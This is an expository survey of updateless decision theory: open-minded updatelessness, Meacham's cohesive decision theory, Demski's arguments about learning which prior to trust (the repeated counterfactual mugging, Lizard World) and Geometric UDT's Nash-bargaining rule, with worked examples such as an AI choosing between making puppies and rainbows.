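Closed-mindedness avoids this kind of exploitation, since no new thought can make Alice swerve. Macé and colleagues also define a less drastic alternative, unexploitable open-minded updatelessness. Such an agent revises its policy like any other open-minded agent unless doing so would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

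The unexploitable variant differs from closed-mindedness in the No-mega example, provided that neither being gains from making the agent think of No-mega. Refusing Omega is better than paying under the revised prior. A closed-minded agent pays anyway, while an agent following either open-minded rule refuses. But in Chicken, the unexploitable variant gives the same result as closed-mindedness. Alice stays with ddd because switching to dds would let the normal predictor profit.

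No rule can be both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable in every case, as Chicken shows. Any policy must have Alice either dare or swerve at h3. When p is above 1/10, daring there (ddd) is not ex-ante optimal, and swerving there (dds) is exploitable. When p is below 1/10, the conflict disappears because Alice has no wish to change her policy. Macé and colleagues describe roughly when such conflicts arise. An adversary must be able to make the agent aware of something that changes its mind in the adversary's favour. The change must also be bad for the agent in the worlds where the adversary does this, yet best on average over all the worlds the agent now considers possible.

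Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal rule and say that the other rule "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation". They argue that Alice now endorses her revised prior, and by that prior ddd is a worse policy than dds. If she finds it unacceptable to follow the worse policy, she has to accept that someone may sometimes exploit her. They add that the problem with ddd also matters in practice, because the crazy predictor dares, so she will become aware of it in exactly the games where she is about to crash into it.

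The unexploitable variant of the rule ignores how likely exploitation is, so there is no upper limit on how much an agent can lose by refusing to be exploited. Suppose that Alice's revised prior gives the crazy type 99%. Under this variant she still dares at h3, because a normal predictor would gain if she swerved. She accepts an average payoff of −9.9 instead of −1 to avoid losing 1 in one game out of a hundred. This seems hard to justify unless one regards exploitation as bad in itself, apart from the lost payoff.

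The payoffs also suggest that an agent can be exploited in this sense without having planned poorly. If Alice had known about both types from the beginning and given each a probability of 1/2, she would swerve when dared and lose the same 1 to the normal predictor. She would not count as exploited, because nobody would have made her aware of anything. This comparison does not settle whether it matters that a rival can choose when to make an agent aware of something, and critics of the proposal think it matters a great deal.

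### When an open-minded agent would choose to close its mind

An agent that has followed the ex-ante optimal rule so far may not want to go on following it. Macé and colleagues define the rule only up to a given history for this reason. They think that an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded, committing itself from then on to a policy it already knows, only if at least one of three conditions holds:

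- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent believes that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it does not endorse now.
- The agent's surroundings respond differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents, even when everything else is equal.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) is about decision rules in general, but it discusses cases that help explain the condition about beliefs and preferences. Someone who knows that a coin has landed heads, and knows that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it, would do well to fix her bets now. Someone who cares only about the happiness of others, but expects to care only about money later, has a reason to constrain her later choices. In both cases, the reason to decide now is that she expects to apply her usual rule with worse information or different values, not that the rule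 itself is flawed. An open-minded agent might have a similar worry about its future priors, particularly if other agents can influence which hypotheses occur to it.

Alice may meet the condition about her surroundings before the game begins. Suppose that she is aware only of the normal predictor but suspects that some unknown later thought could make her swerve. Her present prior includes no predictor against which swerving would help. If she stays open-minded, the normal predictor may find such a thought and she will lose 1, whereas she will get 0 if she makes herself closed-minded. So if she can bind herself, the best policy by her present prior includes doing so, and she will still be bound when the crazy predictor arrives.

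The agent might hold back if she expects her later prior to be better than her present one. She can expect this without knowing what the later prior will be, as in Demski's example of Alice and the better-informed Bob. But she would then be giving weight to her future judgement, which the ex-ante optimal rule, as Macé and colleagues define it, doesn't allow, because it ranks policies by the prior that suits her current awareness. They acknowledge that their framework can't model what an agent believes about its own beliefs after further growth in awareness, which a full treatment would require. They also leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values as well as about the facts.

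This gap matters because open-mindedness is meant to prevent advanced AI systems from making catastrophic commitments early on, when they have thought of too few hypotheses. It helps a system that is still free to revise its policy, but it helps much less once the system has chosen to give up that freedom.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham had arrived at a similar way of planning for a different reason. He was responding to a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which ordinary decision theory leads an agent to disaster. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever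 she does about the other pieces, taking one more makes her slightly better off and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by taking none.

Arntzenius and his co-authors blame this on Eve's inability to bind herself in advance to stop after, say, the hundredth piece, not on the theory. Meacham replies that this only means she would be all right in some other situation. In her actual situation, where she can't bind herself, she would do better to follow a different rule and do what she would have bound herself to do.

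He calls a rule of this kind cohesive decision theory. It ranks complete strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face. With ic for the agent's initial credences (its degrees of belief) and iu for its initial utilities, the value of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over every possible world w, and ic(w : S) is the initial credence in w on the supposition that the agent follows S. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to the present decision. This is very close to UDT 1.1, which likewise ranks whole policies by probabilities the agent held at the start. One difference is that Meacham's strategies take as input the agent's current credences, its utilities and the acts open to it, where a policy in UDT takes observations.

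One objection to Meacham's rule is that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. He replies that this assumes what it is meant to prove if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences. An agent following the rule also doesn't ignore what it has learned, because the best strategy will usually assign different acts to agents with different current credences. He admits that the rule has odd results. For example, a recovering alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar, but expects that she would drink if she went, should go under this rule. The strategy of going and not drinking has the highest value, and the rule ranks strategies on the supposition that the agent will carry them out.

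The open-minded rule rests on the same assumption. When Alice revises her policy, she evaluates each candidate as if she would follow it to the end, even though she has just abandoned one policy and may well abandon the next.

The implications of Meacham's theory for an agent with a new hypothesis depend on how we interpret the initial credences. He considers three readings in a footnote. They could be the agent's first actual credences, though he finds it arbitrary to give these such authority. They could be what he calls ur-priors, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Or, following a suggestion by Dennis Whitcomb, they could be the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

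These readings lead to different actions in Chicken. Alice's actual first credences did not include the crazy predictor, so planning by them gives ddd and makes her closed-minded. If she plans by the credences she ought to have had, she includes the crazy predictor and swerves whenever its probability is above 1/10. Open-minded updatelessness roughly combines this second reading with letting an agent revise its view of those credences as it thinks of more hypotheses. An ideal subject would have thought of every hypothesis at the start. Alice can't plan by that subject's credences, so she has to use the best prior over the hypotheses she has thought of so far.

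Whether an agent that plans in this way is admitting an earlier mistake may depend on whether its ur-priors already covered the new hypothesis. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, describes two ways of using ur-priors to explain how someone should respond to a theory she had never considered. Her ur-priors may have covered the theory all along, in which case she was wrong to be certain that one of the old theories was true, and she is now correcting that error. Or learning of the theory may change her ur-priors, in which case she was not at fault before or after.

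Open-mindedness in planning is easier to defend if Alice is correcting an error when she revises her prior. If her old prior was a mistake, so was the policy she based on it, and she has little reason to follow it. If her old prior was faultless and she now simply has a different one, each policy is best by a prior that was rational for her to hold, so she needs a further reason to prefer the later policy. Macé and colleagues speak of the prior the agent "should have assigned", which sounds like error correction. But it seems harsh to say that Alice should have thought of everything that might one day occur to her.

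In practice, she may also be unsure which prior she should have had. Meacham gives a second formula that allows for this. It averages over the initial credences the agent might have had, weighting each by how likely the agent currently considers it, and uses current utilities in place of initial ones:

CoEU₂(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σ icᵢ(w : S) × u(w).

Here cr stands for the agent's current credences, u for its current utilities, and each icᵢ is one candidate for the initial credences. Suppose Alice considers it equally plausible that her initial credence in the crazy predictor should have been 1/2 or 1/20. Always daring is worth −5 if 1/2 is right and −0.5 if 1/20 is right, which averages to −2.75. Swerving at h3 is worth −1 in either case, so she swerves. If she later became 95% confident that 1/20 was right, always daring would be worth 0.95 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × (−5) = −0.725, and she would dare.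 Her opinion about which prior to plan by would have changed, although the candidate priors would be the same and she would not have thought of any new type of predictor. Under this formula, she can let experience shape that opinion.

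## Learning over time which prior is right

In the last example, Alice changed her mind about which prior to use for planning, even though she hadn't thought of any new type of predictor. Demski argues that updateless agents need something like this, because an agent that always plans by its original prior may fail to learn. Its policy can still respond to what it observes, but possibilities that it ruled out long ago keep their full weight in its plans.

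### Paying Omega every week

Demski begins with a repeated counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a fair coin once. It lands tails, Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 because of the same coin flip, and it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each week that a simulated copy of the agent paid.

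These are the stakes of Nesov's original version, so each weekly payment is worth $4,950 under the prior. Demski assumes that every dollar is equally valuable and that the agent discounts future money, which keeps the total finite. If a dollar next week is worth 99 cents today, always paying is worth $4,950 / (1 − 0.99) = $495,000. Skipping any week only removes a positive term from the sum. After 100 weeks the agent has paid $10,000 and received nothing, but the calculation for the next payment is the same as for the first.

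If a new coin were flipped each week, the agent would lose $100 in about half the weeks and receive $10,000 in the others, so it would see its savings grow and experience would support the policy. But with a single coin for all the weeks, it will never see any benefit. Demski expects many readers who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

That feeling doesn't prove much, because the repeated mugging is equivalent to a single one in which Omega asks for installments instead of a lump sum. Anyone who thinks the first payment is right can therefore consistently make the rest.

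### Lizard World

Demski's stronger argument concerns how an agent gets a suitable prior. Philosophers who say that an updateless agent pays Omega usually give it a prior that matches the story, with a fair coin and a reliable predictor. A real agent would start with a broad prior, covering many ways the world might be, and would have to learn from evidence about Omega over time that it was in such a story. It would then pay only if nothing else in its original prior gave it a strong enough reason to refuse.

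Suppose the prior also includes Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They give a large reward to any agent whose policy is the one an updateful agent would follow if the lizards offered no reward. An agent that refuses Omega on Earth therefore earns a reward in Lizard World.

How large must the reward be to change what the agent does on Earth? Let e be the prior probability that the agent is on Earth and playing a single round of Omega's game, λ the prior probability of Lizard World, and R the reward. Paying Omega adds 4,950e dollars to the value of a policy, and refusing adds λR. The agent refuses if

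R > 4,950 × e / λ.

| Prior probability of Omega's game (e) | Prior probability of Lizard World (λ) | The agent refuses Omega if the reward exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | $4,950 |
| 99/100 | 1/100 | $490,050 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $4,950,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $4,950 |

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A broad prior may make Lizard World very improbable, but it probably makes Omega's game very improbable too. The agent has lived on Earth for years and has never seen a lizard hand out a reward, but this makes no difference either, because an updateless agent still uses the value of λ it started with. An updateful agent would have reduced λ to almost nothing by now.

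No-mega, the being that rewards agents for refusing Omega, changes the agent's decision by the same arithmetic as Lizard World. But the agent thought of No-mega late, whereas Lizard World was in its prior from the start, so revising the prior when a new hypothesis turns up doesn't help with Lizard World. An open-minded agent would stop letting Lizard World determine its decision only if, on reflection, it decided that it should have given Lizard World less weight at the start.

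Updateful agents can also have strange hypotheses. One might give up apples for life because it believes a god will reward this after death. But it can lose that belief if the evidence goes against it, and its designers can correct its estimate of what abstaining is worth. Neither remedy reduces the original probability of Lizard World. A prior that favours simple hypotheses may not reduce it much either, since the hypothesis that lizards reward refusal everywhere doesn't need a detailed description of Earth.

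A better reply is that the prior may also contain anti-lizards, who punish what the lizards reward. If the lizards have a probability of 2%, the anti-lizards have 1%, and their stakes are equal, the lizards influence the agent only as much as a 1% hypothesis would. Such pairs probably won't all cancel exactly, but partial cancellation makes the problem less common than Demski's essay suggests. A limit on how good any outcome can be also helps. If nothing is worth more than $4.95 million to the agent, the lizards can't affect its answer to Omega once λ is below a thousandth of e.

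### Two definitions of learning

Demski defines learning for such an agent in two ways. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₙ the result of updating P₀ on the first n observations.

An agent satisfies *Learning-UDT* if, for every n, there is a time tₙ after which all its decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.

An agent satisfies *Eventual Learning* if, at each time t, it follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases monotonically without bound.

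An agent that satisfies Learning-UDT must, from some point on, do what P₀ recommends. The same holds for P₁, P₂ and so on, so all these probabilities must end up recommending the same actions. Apart from some early behaviour, this is ordinary UDT with a prior that permits learning. Eventual Learning instead changes the decision theory. The agent plans by old beliefs, as an updateless agent does, but keeps replacing them with less old ones.

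According to Demski, an agent that satisfies both Eventual Learning and UDT also satisfies Learning-UDT. Strictly, this needs another assumption, because an action might be worth taking by P₀ and all the later probabilities but not by P₁. Suppose the first two observations each had even odds. An action gains 1 in the agent's actual branch (the course of events it is in), loses 3 in a branch that the second observation excluded, and gains 3 in a branch that the first excluded. By P₁ the action is worth (1 − 3)/2 = −1. By P₀ it is worth (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, and by P₂ and all later probabilities it is also worth 1.

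In the repeated mugging, P₀ recommends paying every week. Once the agent has updated on tails, every later set of beliefs recommends refusing. No agent can do both, so none can satisfy Learning-UDT in this situation. An agent can satisfy the definition only if its prior excludes such offers or gives them too little weight to matter.

An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning eventually stops paying. For example, suppose it plans by P₀ for the first 100 weeks, and after that by the beliefs it had 100 weeks earlier. It pays for 100 weeks, a total of $10,000, and then begins to plan knowing that the coin landed tails. After 100 weeks on Earth, it is likewise free of the lizards. But if Omega flips a new coin every week, the agent never stops paying, because the latest flip is always more recent than the beliefs it plans by. Demski wants an agent to learn to pay in that case. Neither definition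 specifies how quickly the agent should learn, and a completely updateful agent, with f(t) = t, also satisfies Eventual Learning.

The delay creates a problem, because Omega could flip the coin and wait two years before asking for money. An agent with a delay of 100 weeks would refuse to pay, and Omega, foreseeing this, would give it nothing if the coin landed heads. In effect, the agent's commitments would expire after 100 weeks. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show how easily a UDT agent can refuse to learn, and does not present it as a requirement of rationality.

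A review of Demski's essay accepts that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. The reviewer compares this to the problem of irreversible traps, where an agent careful enough to avoid them must rely on its prior and will miss some opportunities. The reviewer proposes that an agent be updateless about physical facts but learn about logical ones. Such an agent would keep paying Omega when a coin flip decides the outcome, but would eventually stop if a digit of pi decided it. The reviewer believes that a formal version of this view implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

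### Whether the original prior deserves to be trusted

The objection about self-modification applies to Eventual Learning. Judged by P₀, an agent that stops paying Omega after 100 weeks gives up $4,950 in every later week. At the start, it would therefore spend a good deal on a device that forced it to keep paying.

The alternative is to keep UDT and choose a prior in which distant branches have only limited effects on one another. The interlocutor in Demski's essay replies that Demski must either explain why reality limits those effects or admit to recommending a delusion. Demski concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that reality does not rule out Lizard World or Omega's weekly visits.

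Demski answers that the $4,950 a week is a loss only according to P₀, and the dispute is about whether to trust P₀. For an agent that trusts its prior, being updateless is best whenever being updateful is, and in some other cases too. The prior in a textbook problem deserves this trust because the probabilities are stipulated. But the broad prior that an agent starts with contains a lot of nonsense. Demski thinks such an agent would probably modify itself anyway, out of ignorance.

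This answer explains why someone designing an agent might not want it to obey P₀ for ever. It is less clear that it gives the agent itself a reason to hold back at the start, when it has only P₀ to judge by. The agent could expect its later beliefs to be better. The interlocutor accepts this but thinks it makes a separate rule for changing priors unnecessary. If A trusts B's probabilities, then A's probability for X, on learning that B's is y, should also be y:

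P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y.

So an agent that trusts its later beliefs will use ordinary conditioning to adopt them as soon as it learns what they are. Demski replies that this may be impossible for a finite agent. The agent would have to fit every way its later beliefs might turn out inside its present beliefs, and the later ones may be as large or larger. The interlocutor takes this to mean that updating is an approximation to UDT that needs less computation. Demski resists the suggestion that UDT is the ideal and offers a thought experiment.

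### An AI that is unsure which prior is the human one

Suppose that people have discovered the correct human utility function and can build a working updateless AI to maximise it, so they only have to choose its prior. The interlocutor would give it exactly the human prior, because a broader prior would make the AI sacrifice human interests for the sake of worlds that people don't believe in, and a prior that included too much knowledge would stop it from making trades that people would endorse.

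But people can't write down their own prior in full. Suppose they have narrowed it to two candidates, H₁ and H₂, which a superintelligent AI could tell apart but they can't. H₁ is the right one, and judged by H₁, H₂ is so bad that even an AI that gave each candidate a weight of one half would cause a catastrophe. The interlocutor agrees that this AI should find out which candidate is correct and then stop giving weight to the other. Demski concludes that people are in the same position as the AI: they are still working out which prior to use, so they should not commit to one yet.

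UDT doesn't obviously fail here, because an ordinary updateless policy can have the AI investigate and then act on the answer. In a simpler case, an AI doesn't know whether people value puppies or rainbows, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. Filling the universe with what people value is worth 90 if that is puppies and 100 if it is rainbows, because rainbows are easier to make. The AI will learn which one people value before it acts.

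| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own universe | Each hypothesis values both universes |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other one | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the updateless AI learns without difficulty. In the last column, the puppy hypothesis also counts puppies made in the universe where people value rainbows, and the rainbow hypothesis also counts rainbows made in the universe where people value puppies. Always making puppies scores 90 in each universe under the puppy hypothesis and nothing under the rainbow hypothesis, so it averages (180 + 0)/2 = 90. Always making rainbows averages (0 + 200)/2 = 100, which is better than acting on what the AI discovers, so the AI makes rainbows even after finding that people value puppies.

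The case for learning the prior therefore depends on hypotheses that, like Lizard World, give the agent reasons to act a certain way in worlds where other hypotheses are true. Some of these may be reasonable, since a person can care about what happens in worlds other than their own. Someone who thinks that all such hypotheses make sense may see nothing wrong with UDT's verdict. Demski argues that a broad prior will contain many that don't make sense, and that it is hard to exclude them without learning.

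Learning the prior is not guaranteed to be safe. A predictor could punish an agent for changing which prior it endorses, just as it could punish one for updating on the result of a coin flip.

Demski also has to explain what makes a prior correct. If probabilities are only degrees of belief, no coin is fair, since it will land one way or the other. Demski wants a standard that goes beyond accuracy about a single flip, and suggests that a coin counts as fair if one can naturally see the flip as part of a long series with about half heads and no other exploitable pattern. This works well for coins, but it is harder to say what series Lizard World belongs to.

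### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

An updateless agent can sometimes learn without a new rule. The mugging with practice flips, which Demski and colleagues published in 2025, shows when the agent's original prior is enough. The stakes are $10 on heads and $100 on tails, and every bias of the coin is equally likely at first. If k of m practice flips land heads, the next flip has probability (k + 1)/(m + 2) of landing heads.

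In Version A, where Omega considers only the practice flips that actually occurred, the agent pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight flips, the chance is 9/10, and paying gains the agent $1 on average (100 × 1/10 − 10 × 9/10). After nine heads in nine flips, the chance is 10/11, and the agent would break even on average by paying. After ten heads in ten flips, the chance is 11/12, and the agent refuses because paying would lose it 83 cents on average.

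In Version B, the chance of the $100 on tails equals the agent's average chance of paying over all the practice flips it might have seen, so a run of ten heads doesn't change it. Paying after that run costs the agent 10 × 11/12 = $9.17 on average. But it raises the chance of a reward in every tails world, including those where the practice flips went differently. Tails had a probability of one half before any flips, so this is worth 100 × 1/2 = $50 for each unit of probability that the run had at the start, which is $40.83 more than paying costs.

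The reason for the difference is visible in the formula for expected utility. Let φ be the supposition that the agent gives a certain answer to the observation o₁. Then

E_p(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) × E_p(u | φ, o),

where the sum runs over all the observations o that the agent might make. If its answer to o₁ changes neither the probability of any observation nor the expected utility after the others, every other term is the same whatever it answers. The agent then only has to maximise E_p(u | φ, o₁), which is what an updateful agent does. In Version B, and in Lizard World, the answer also changes other terms.

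Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for what an agent learns by thinking. To make up for its terrible early prior, an agent with limited computing power should act as if it had updated on its later reasoning whenever that helps. They do not yet know how to do this, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation. If every change of mind counts, an observation is the agent's complete list of beliefs, and a sentence describing that list is much longer than any the agent has so far assigned a probability to.

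### Limiting the effects of other branches

Diffractor approaches the problem through learning theory, which looks for methods that eventually do well in every environment in some set. No method can do this for the set of all environments that respond to the agent's whole policy. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards an agent for following it and punishes every departure. By the time an agent has found out by experiment which of these environments it is in, it may already have departed from the policy that environment rewards.

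The number of policies is also a problem. With two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 situations to plan for and 2¹⁰²³ policies. Diffractor concludes that progress requires a narrower set of environments with more structure. One objection is that an agent learning about such a set is just updating. Diffractor replies that UDT 1.1 already depends on a vast amount of information about the environment. Its users put that information into the prior without explaining where it came from.

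One restriction is to assume that the effects of different decisions add up. A decision's influence on an event is how much the event's probability changes when the agent switches its action in that decision. If this amount doesn't depend on the rest of the agent's policy, the influences of all its decisions on one event can total at most 1, since otherwise some policy would push the event's probability above 1 or below 0.

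This limit greatly reduces the lizards' influence. If their reward depends equally on 1,000 decisions, each decision can change the reward's probability by at most a tenth of a percentage point. When e and λ are equal, the reward must now exceed $4.95 million, instead of $4,950, to change one answer to Omega. But the limit doesn't stop an agent from paying in the repeated mugging, because each weekly payment influences a separate event, whether the agent receives that week's $10,000 if the coin lands heads.

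Demski suggests two justifications for limits of this kind. First, learning theorists often assume that an environment contains no deadly traps, since nobody could safely explore it otherwise, and a limit on the effects between branches might play the same role. Such an assumption makes learning possible to study but doesn't show that real environments satisfy it. Second, an agent with finite computing power can't believe in infinitely many specific connections between branches. This might explain why real agents avoid the worst cases, though Demski offers it only as a suspicion.

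In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post of the series, Diffractor asks which of an agent's earlier selves it should defer to. The agent should use its present beliefs to evaluate a decision's ordinary effects on the future. If the decision affects the agent's past, through someone who predicted it, the agent should evaluate those effects using the beliefs of the past self they reach. It should evaluate effects on other branches using the beliefs of its latest self that did not yet know which branch it would be in, because that self has the most information of any that still had a reason to commit to the decision.

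An agent following these rules would use what it learned from the practice flips in Version A. It would also keep paying Omega in the repeated mugging, because its most recent self that hadn't seen the coin gave heads a probability of one half. But the ordinary consequences of keeping an old promise can outweigh the promise if they turn out far worse than the earlier self expected. For example, the agent could break a promise to save the world, even if the promise was important enough to keep when one life was at stake.

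The rules favour recent beliefs because waiting usually helps. An agent choosing between two boxes, one of which holds $100, expects $50 if it must choose now and $100 if it will first learn which box is full. The same post gives conditions under which an agent that reasons by logical induction comes to prefer thinking longer. The most doubtful condition is that the agent values deciding on an action now no more than it expects its later self to value that action if it waits. This fails against a rival who can see a commitment but can't predict a later choice, such as a driver who would notice that Alice had thrown away her steering wheel but couldn't predict that she would choose not to swerve. It also fails if the agent expects its later self to misjudge the consequences.

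Diffractor admitted to still being somewhat confused about when to defer, and had not managed to combine the method with a logical inductor. Diffractor planned ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but the series lists only five. Demski's question of when a rich prior would let an ordinary updateless agent learn therefore has only a partial answer.

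## Treating the choice of policy as a bargain between hypotheses

An ordinary updateless agent averages over its hypotheses, so a policy that does very well under one of them can be chosen even if it is worthless under another. *Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) proposes that the agent choose its policy as if the hypotheses were parties to a negotiation, with a guaranteed minimum for each. Demski had argued a year earlier that updateless agents need to learn which prior is right, but offered no concrete rule. The post also turns some of Macé and colleagues' ideas about open-mindedness into an explicit formula.

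### How averaging can ignore a hypothesis

The AI from the earlier example thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it will learn which before it acts. It makes whatever people value if each hypothesis counts only its own world, but it makes rainbows in both worlds if each hypothesis counts both equally. The table shows each policy's value under each hypothesis in the second case.

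| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make whichever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make the other one | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |

If people value puppies, they get nothing they want from an AI that knows exactly what they want.

Diffractor, who discovered the problem, calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbors". If the puppy hypothesis is true, rainbow world doesn't exist, but puppies there can still count because one world can contain facts about another. For example, someone in puppy world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow world, and mathematics arguably contains a good enough description of both. Similarly, a person who thinks torture is wrong may hope that there is none even in a possible world whose inhabitants approve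 of it. The problem can also arise without such values, if Omega simulates rainbow world from inside puppy world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what the AI does in the simulation. An agent could give all these hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski objects that human values may well be nosy.

### The rule

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, applies when several parties can all gain by agreeing but prefer different agreements. Among the agreements that leave nobody worse off than no agreement, it selects the one with the largest product of the parties' gains. For instance, it ranks gains of 5 and 4 (product 20) above gains of 8 and 1 (product 8), although both pairs add up to 9.

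In *Geometric UDT*, nobody actually negotiates. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and works out the policy π_b that an updateful agent would follow. This policy is the disagreement point, the fallback if there is no agreement. The agent then chooses

the policy π that maximises ∏ᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)].

The symbol ∏ᵢ means the agent multiplies together the brackets for all the hypotheses. Each bracket is the amount by which π beats the fallback if that hypothesis is true.

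This version gives every hypothesis the same influence on the product, however improbable it is. Demski also suggests a version that uses the probabilities as exponents:

the policy π that maximises ∏ᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)]^P(Hᵢ).

The probabilities have to be exponents, because multiplying each bracket by a fixed probability would change every policy's score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. The proposal's name comes from Scott Garrabrant's work on "geometric rationality". As *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, maximising a product picks the same option as maximising a geometric mean.

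Multiplying gains has the advantage that the hypotheses need no common unit of value. If the agent counted puppies in dozens, every product would shrink by the same factor and the choice would stay the same. *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare* (Lensberg, 1985) summarizes four conditions that together single out Nash's solution, and this independence from units is one of them. The other three require the solution to leave no improvement unused, treat parties alike when their situations are alike, and stay the same when alternatives it did not select are removed. Demski picked Nash's solution mostly out of habit and says other bargaining solutions might do as well.

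The fallback matters more to the proposal, since it sets the guaranteed minimum. If people value puppies, they get at least as much as they would have got from an updateful AI. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies Nash's solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if bargaining failed. Someone has to choose the fallback, which they call the disagreement point, and they discuss several candidates, including the worst available outcome under each theory.

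### What the bargain chooses

When both hypotheses count both worlds, the fallback is to make whatever people value, which is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis, or (100, 90). If s is the AI's total effort on rainbows across the two worlds, from 0 (puppies in both) to 2 (rainbows in both), the values are 100s and 90(2 − s). Any change in s raises one value and lowers the other, so no policy beats the fallback under both hypotheses, and the bargain keeps (100, 90).

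The result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better under one hypothesis without being worse under another. Some prior therefore makes it a best policy by ordinary updateless standards. Demski calls this the fair prior, in contrast to the agent's honest prior, which is one half for each hypothesis. Here the fair prior gives 9/19 to rainbows and 10/19 to puppies, because 100 × 9/19 = 90 × 10/19. But under these weights every policy in the table scores 1,800/19, or about 94.7, including the policy of always making rainbows. An ordinary updateless AI with the fair prior would be indifferent among them, so that prior alone would not protect people who value puppies.

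The bargain achieves more when each world is better at producing what people in the other world value. For example, suppose rainbow world can produce 100 units of rainbow value or 180 of puppy value, and puppy world can produce 200 units of rainbow value or 90 of puppy value.

| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make whichever people value (the fallback) | 100 | 90 | 0 |
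| Make the other one | 200 | 180 | 100 × 90 = 9,000 |
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | Not allowed |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 270 | Not allowed |

The AI makes puppies in rainbow world and rainbows in puppy world, which doubles the value under both hypotheses. An updateful AI would not make this trade. An ordinary updateless AI would make it if the hypotheses were equally likely, since the trade would average 190 and always making rainbows would average 150. But if the prior probability of the rainbow hypothesis were 70%, the trade would average 194 and always making rainbows would average 210, so that AI would again make only rainbows.

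When the rainbow hypothesis has a probability of 70%, the unweighted bargain still results in the full trade. The weighted bargain returns 5% of rainbow world's resources to rainbows, giving values of (205, 171). The rainbow hypothesis gets slightly more because of its higher probability, but the puppy hypothesis still gets far more than its minimum.

The guarantee depends on the fallback, though. In the earlier case with no gains from trade, the updateful fallback keeps the result at (100, 90) even if rainbows have 70% probability. If the agent instead bargained from the worst outcome under each hypothesis, (0, 0), the weighted rule would give (140, 54).

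A commenter on *Geometric UDT* suggested a simpler fix, in which the AI matches the values it finds in its own world and ignores the others. This also gives (100, 90), without any bargaining. In the illustration, however, the AI would miss a trade that is worth making under both hypotheses.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, connect bargains of this kind with learning. They consider an agent that acts for several people. John Harsanyi had shown that if the people share a prior, a Pareto-optimal agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell prove that if their priors differ, the weights should shift over time towards the people whose priors fit the agent's observations. For example, if one person's prior gave an observation a probability of 90% and another's gave it 10%, seeing it would raise the first person's weight relative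 to the second's ninefold. An agent that settles its whole policy in advance can therefore still act as if it were learning whom to trust.

Nosy hypotheses disrupt this. If the puppy hypothesis is nosy, the value of a policy under it depends partly on what the AI does after seeing that people value rainbows, even though the AI would never see that if the hypothesis were true. Evidence against the hypothesis therefore no longer removes it from the decision, and only the fallback keeps the AI responsive to what it finds.

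### The objection that the AI should make rainbows

The pseudonymous commenter cousin_it thinks there is no mistake for the bargain to correct. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world the AI is in, the AI gains nothing by finding out, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. On this view, the example seems wrong only because real people instead want the AI to follow a good process for discovering their values, and a well-built AI would simply do that.

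Demski replied that the even odds can mean two things. If they mean that people want an equal mixture of the two values, the AI should make rainbows. But they may instead express uncertainty about which of the two values people hold. In that case, it is best for people if the AI maximises their true values, and the bargain comes close to this if the AI is good at learning values. When cousin_it answered that nosiness reduces the second case to the first, Demski said they disagreed about whether an agent should always maximise its explicit estimate of expected utility. Demski would rather have guarantees about the true values, much as a statistician may want a method that works whatever the true frequency in the population is.

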